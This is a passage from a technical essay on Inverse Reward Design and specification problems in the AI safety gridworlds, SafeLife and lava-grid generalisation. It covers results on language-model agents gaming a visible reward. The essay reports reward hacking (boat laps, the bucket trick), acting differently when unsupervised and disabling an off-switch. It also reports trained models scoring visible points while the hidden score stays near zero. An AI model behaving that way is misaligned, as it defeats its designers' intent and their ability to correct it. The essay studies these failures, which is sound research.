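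The evidence is weaker if Rob predicts his own behaviour as IRD's model does, by choosing at random among equally good routes. He would then expect to make about half the possible progress. The difference would be 5 points and the factor about 150, so the evidence would still count against the reward Alice really has in mind.

IRD's exact formula compares the proxy only with other rewards that Alice could have written, so if none of them produced laps, her choice of the proxy would be no evidence that she dislikes laps. Both approximations used in Lavaland lack this protection, because when the true reward values progress, they count laps among the alternatives.

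A very low $\beta$ would also limit the damage, but Rob would then learn little about dirt and grass either.

The Lavaland sensor condition avoided this problem because its loophole appeared only on the test map. The boat race could work the same way. Suppose Alice designs her reward on a track where boats can't turn back, so every arrow comes with two steps of progress. Rob learns that the arrow and the two steps are worth 3 points together, but not how those points are divided. With equal, independent priors centred on zero, his average estimate would be 0.6 for the arrow and 1.2 for each step. On a test track where he can turn back, 50 arrow entries without progress would earn 30 points before time costs, compared with 150 for laps, so he would sail laps even if he planned using his average estimates.

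The other specification problems need a similar change before IRD could help. In each, training would have to leave out whatever makes the bad behaviour possible, and Rob would need a feature that distinguishes bad behaviour from good.

| Environment | Bad behaviour that the visible reward encourages | What training would have to leave out | Feature Rob would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Pressing a button that prevents interruptions | The button | Whether interruptions are disabled |
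| Side effects | Pushing a box into a corner | The box | Whether the box can go back |
| Absent supervisor | Crossing a forbidden tile when nobody is watching | Runs without a supervisor | Crossing the tile unsupervised |
| Boat race | Entering the same arrow repeatedly | The ability to turn back | Net progress round the track |
| Tomato watering | Putting a bucket over its head so that all the tomatoes look watered | The bucket | Tomatoes that really are watered |

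Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that the bucket is a trick and not an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler. A modified version of IRD's training could give an answer. If training contained neither device, the number of tomatoes that looked watered would always equal the number that were watered. In the test, the sprinkler would raise both numbers, but the bucket would raise only the number that looked watered. A worst-case planner would therefore use the sprinkler and avoid the bucket, provided that neither device had a new feature.

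That answer depends on a world model that tracks the tomatoes while the bucket blocks the view. If Rob computed his features from the camera image alone, the bucket and the sprinkler would have identical features, so each of his sampled reward functions would give them the same reward.

Leike and colleagues allow methods tested on their suite to ask people for feedback, but not feedback on how the agent behaves in the evaluation environment. Liampas's method of asking about each new environment as the robot meets it would therefore break the suite's rules even if it worked, although it would be sensible outside a benchmark.

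### A box in the corner

The side-effects environment differs from Lavaland in where the harm occurs. A box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On the longer route, the agent pushes it right and could still move it back. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a continuous wall.

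In Lavaland, each feature describes the cell Rob is standing on. These features can't detect that a box is stuck in a corner, because the cells he walks over may be harmless. The posterior needs a feature of the whole trajectory, equal to 1 if the route leaves the box where no sequence of moves can bring it back and 0 otherwise. To compute it, Rob has to search through possible future moves as well as look at the present map.

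A simpler feature that records whether the box has moved wouldn't work, because both routes move the box. The feature would be 1 at the end of either route, so worst-case planning wouldn't favor the longer one. If Rob used his starting state as the reference point, he might never set off.

If Rob had the right feature and there was no box in training, he would be as unsure about a trapped box as he was about lava. He would take the longer route if his prior was wide enough for that doubt to outweigh the extra steps.

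Many other approaches to side effects penalise an agent for changing the world relative to a *baseline*, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. Leike and colleagues observe that the choice of cautious planner in IRD plays roughly the same role as the choice of baseline. The problem with the moved box illustrates this, because the right behaviour depends on which changes count as departures from normal.

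### Side effects that spread

The box stays where the agent leaves it, but in the environment from *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), the effects of an action can spread long after the agent has moved on. The environment runs on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. The agent walks around the grid, creating or removing living cells to earn points, and then leaves through an exit.

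Green patterns on the board are worth nothing to the agent but are easy to disrupt. Removing one cell can alter a pattern several steps later and several cells away. On some boards, *spawners* produce new yellow cells at random, so the board keeps changing even if the agent does nothing. Unlike green patterns, yellow ones soon grow back after being disturbed.

To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley simulate the board twice, once with the agent and once without. They record 1,000 successive states after each run ends and calculate how often each cell was alive. The score measures how much living matter would have to move, and how far, to turn one run's averages into the other's.

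Unlike a count of lava cells, a feature equivalent to this score would require Rob to predict the board's future after each possible route and compare it with a future in which he did nothing. He would have to repeat this many times during inference, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already called planning a bottleneck. A 26×26 SafeLife board has about $10^{203}$ arrangements of living and dead cells, so exact planning is impossible.

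IRD's assumption would fail here too if Alice designed her reward on boards with green patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, to maximise the points. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents stopped wandering, but further training brought no clear improvement in safety. The trained agents trample any green patterns in their way. If Rob took that behaviour as evidence of what Alice wanted, he would infer that she didn't mind the patterns being trampled.

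Boards without green patterns would leave the value of those patterns uncertain, as with lava in Lavaland, but Rob would also need a feature that separates his own effects from changes that would have happened anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley penalised some agents for every cell that differed from the starting board, whatever had caused the difference. On static boards, a moderate penalty gave a reasonable trade-off between points and safety, though the agents still did a lot of damage. On boards with spawners, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners to stop new cells appearing. A worst-case planner that treated every departure from the starting board as doubtful would have the same incentive.

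### Hitting familiar lava

Rob plans with a known map and known rules. In an environment as complicated as SafeLife, he would probably need a learned policy, and learned policies can fail even when the reward is right. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) measured such failures on 5×5 grids with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for touching lava and had 50 steps. It trained on a limited number of layouts and then got one attempt at each new layout.

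The basic agent was a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each move. Even after training on 1,000 layouts until its performance levelled off, it sometimes walked into lava on new ones. Kenton and colleagues reduced these accidents significantly either by averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks or by adding a classifier that blocked any move it classified as likely to end in lava. With more than 100 training layouts, however, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than the basic one.

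Averaging helped here, but it removed Rob's caution. The nine networks all learned from the same correct reward, so when one rated a move into lava highest, it was wrong, and averaging it with the others could correct the error. Rob's samples differ because he doesn't know what Alice wants, and averaging them doesn't bring him any closer to it.

The gains didn't carry over to CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, and combining the five did not significantly reduce accidents. They suspect this is because a bad jump in CoinRun is fatal several steps later, while the fatal move in the gridworld comes one step before the lava. Disagreement among the agents still helped to predict a fall one step ahead after training on 10 levels, but it helped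 less over ten steps or after training on more levels.

These agents were small networks trained from scratch in 2019, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. However, the distinction between knowing that lava is bad and reliably avoiding it still applies.

### Language models on the same grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the nine environments into text and gave them to language models. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but didn't explain the goal or the rewards. The table gives average scores in two of the robustness problems for models not trained on the task. In the island environment, the agent has to reach a goal without walking into the surrounding water.

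| Model | Lava world (best possible about 40) | Island (best possible about 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | 45.5 |

All four are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Their failures in the lava world had little to do with reward. In one run, GPT-5-mini identified the lava and tried to go round it, but miscounted the columns and stepped up into the lava instead of the gap.

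Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the visible reward, and the pattern reversed. Models of every size learned the lava world. It is unclear from the paper whether the test maps had the moved bridge, so the result may show only that the models learned to cross the lake, not that they could cope with a change.

On the island, most of the trained models headed for the water. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook it for the goal because entering either one ends the run. The reward made the mistake worse, since drowning after three steps loses 3 points while wandering for the full 50 steps loses 50. Only one training run of the largest model avoided this and scored near the maximum. Rob would also enter the water if his perception system labelled it as the target, just as he would enter mislabelled lava.

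The boat race results bear more directly on IRD, because optimising the visible reward produced the training behaviour that would mislead it. Before training, the small models scored badly on both the visible and the hidden measures. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 visible points, close to the 25 available in a 50-step run, while their hidden score was near 0.

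Without training on the task or a description of it, Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps and scored 48.4 on the hidden measure, apparently because it recognised a racetrack and guessed that the boat should go round it. In IRD, such knowledge would have to come from the prior over true rewards. A strong enough expectation that boats should go round tracks could outweigh a badly chosen proxy. But a good score can also be accidental, as in the off-switch environment, where the same model did well because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked into it.

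In Çağatan and Zhao's results for the box environment, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 42.4 on the visible reward and 34.1 on the hidden score, a gap they don't treat as the main feature. The penalty is 10 when the box ends in a corner and 5 when it ends against a wall, so a difference of 8.3 means the box ended in a corner in at least two-thirds of the runs.

### The kind of change that Lavaland tests

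Lavaland and the suite's lava world both change the map between training and test, but only Lavaland leaves the value of something uncertain. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies such changes but doesn't distinguish the two environments. It lists five things that can change: the starting state, how states produce observations, how the agent's policy is turned into actions, how the world responds to those actions, and how it generates rewards. Each can change between training and deployment, while the agent continues to learn, or both, which makes 15 combinations if only one thing changes at a time.

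Under this scheme, a layout that stays fixed throughout a run is part of the starting state. Wibowo and colleagues don't discuss either lava environment, but under their rule both count as changes of starting state between training and deployment. So does Lavaland's sensor condition, because the sensors work the same way throughout and lava is the first terrain on which their readings differ. A sensor that broke after training would be a change in observations, and grass that became slippery would be a change in how the world responds. Lavaland tests neither, so it covers one of the 15 combinations.

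Success with one kind of change is poor evidence of success with another. Wibowo and colleagues trained three algorithms on a 30×30 grid and changed one thing at a time after 250 runs. They scored each algorithm from 0 to 1 on how well it coped and recovered. DQN scored 0.84 and PPO 0.39 when the obstacles began to move, but DQN scored 0.53 and PPO 0.73 when the agent's view shifted by one cell.

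Even changes of the same kind can have very different effects. Wibowo and colleagues used published results from a driving simulator to compare several methods trained on highways. They classed both new weather and new road layouts as changes of starting state. One method, SVEA, did slightly better in mildly different weather than it had in training, but lost about 96% of its performance on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels.
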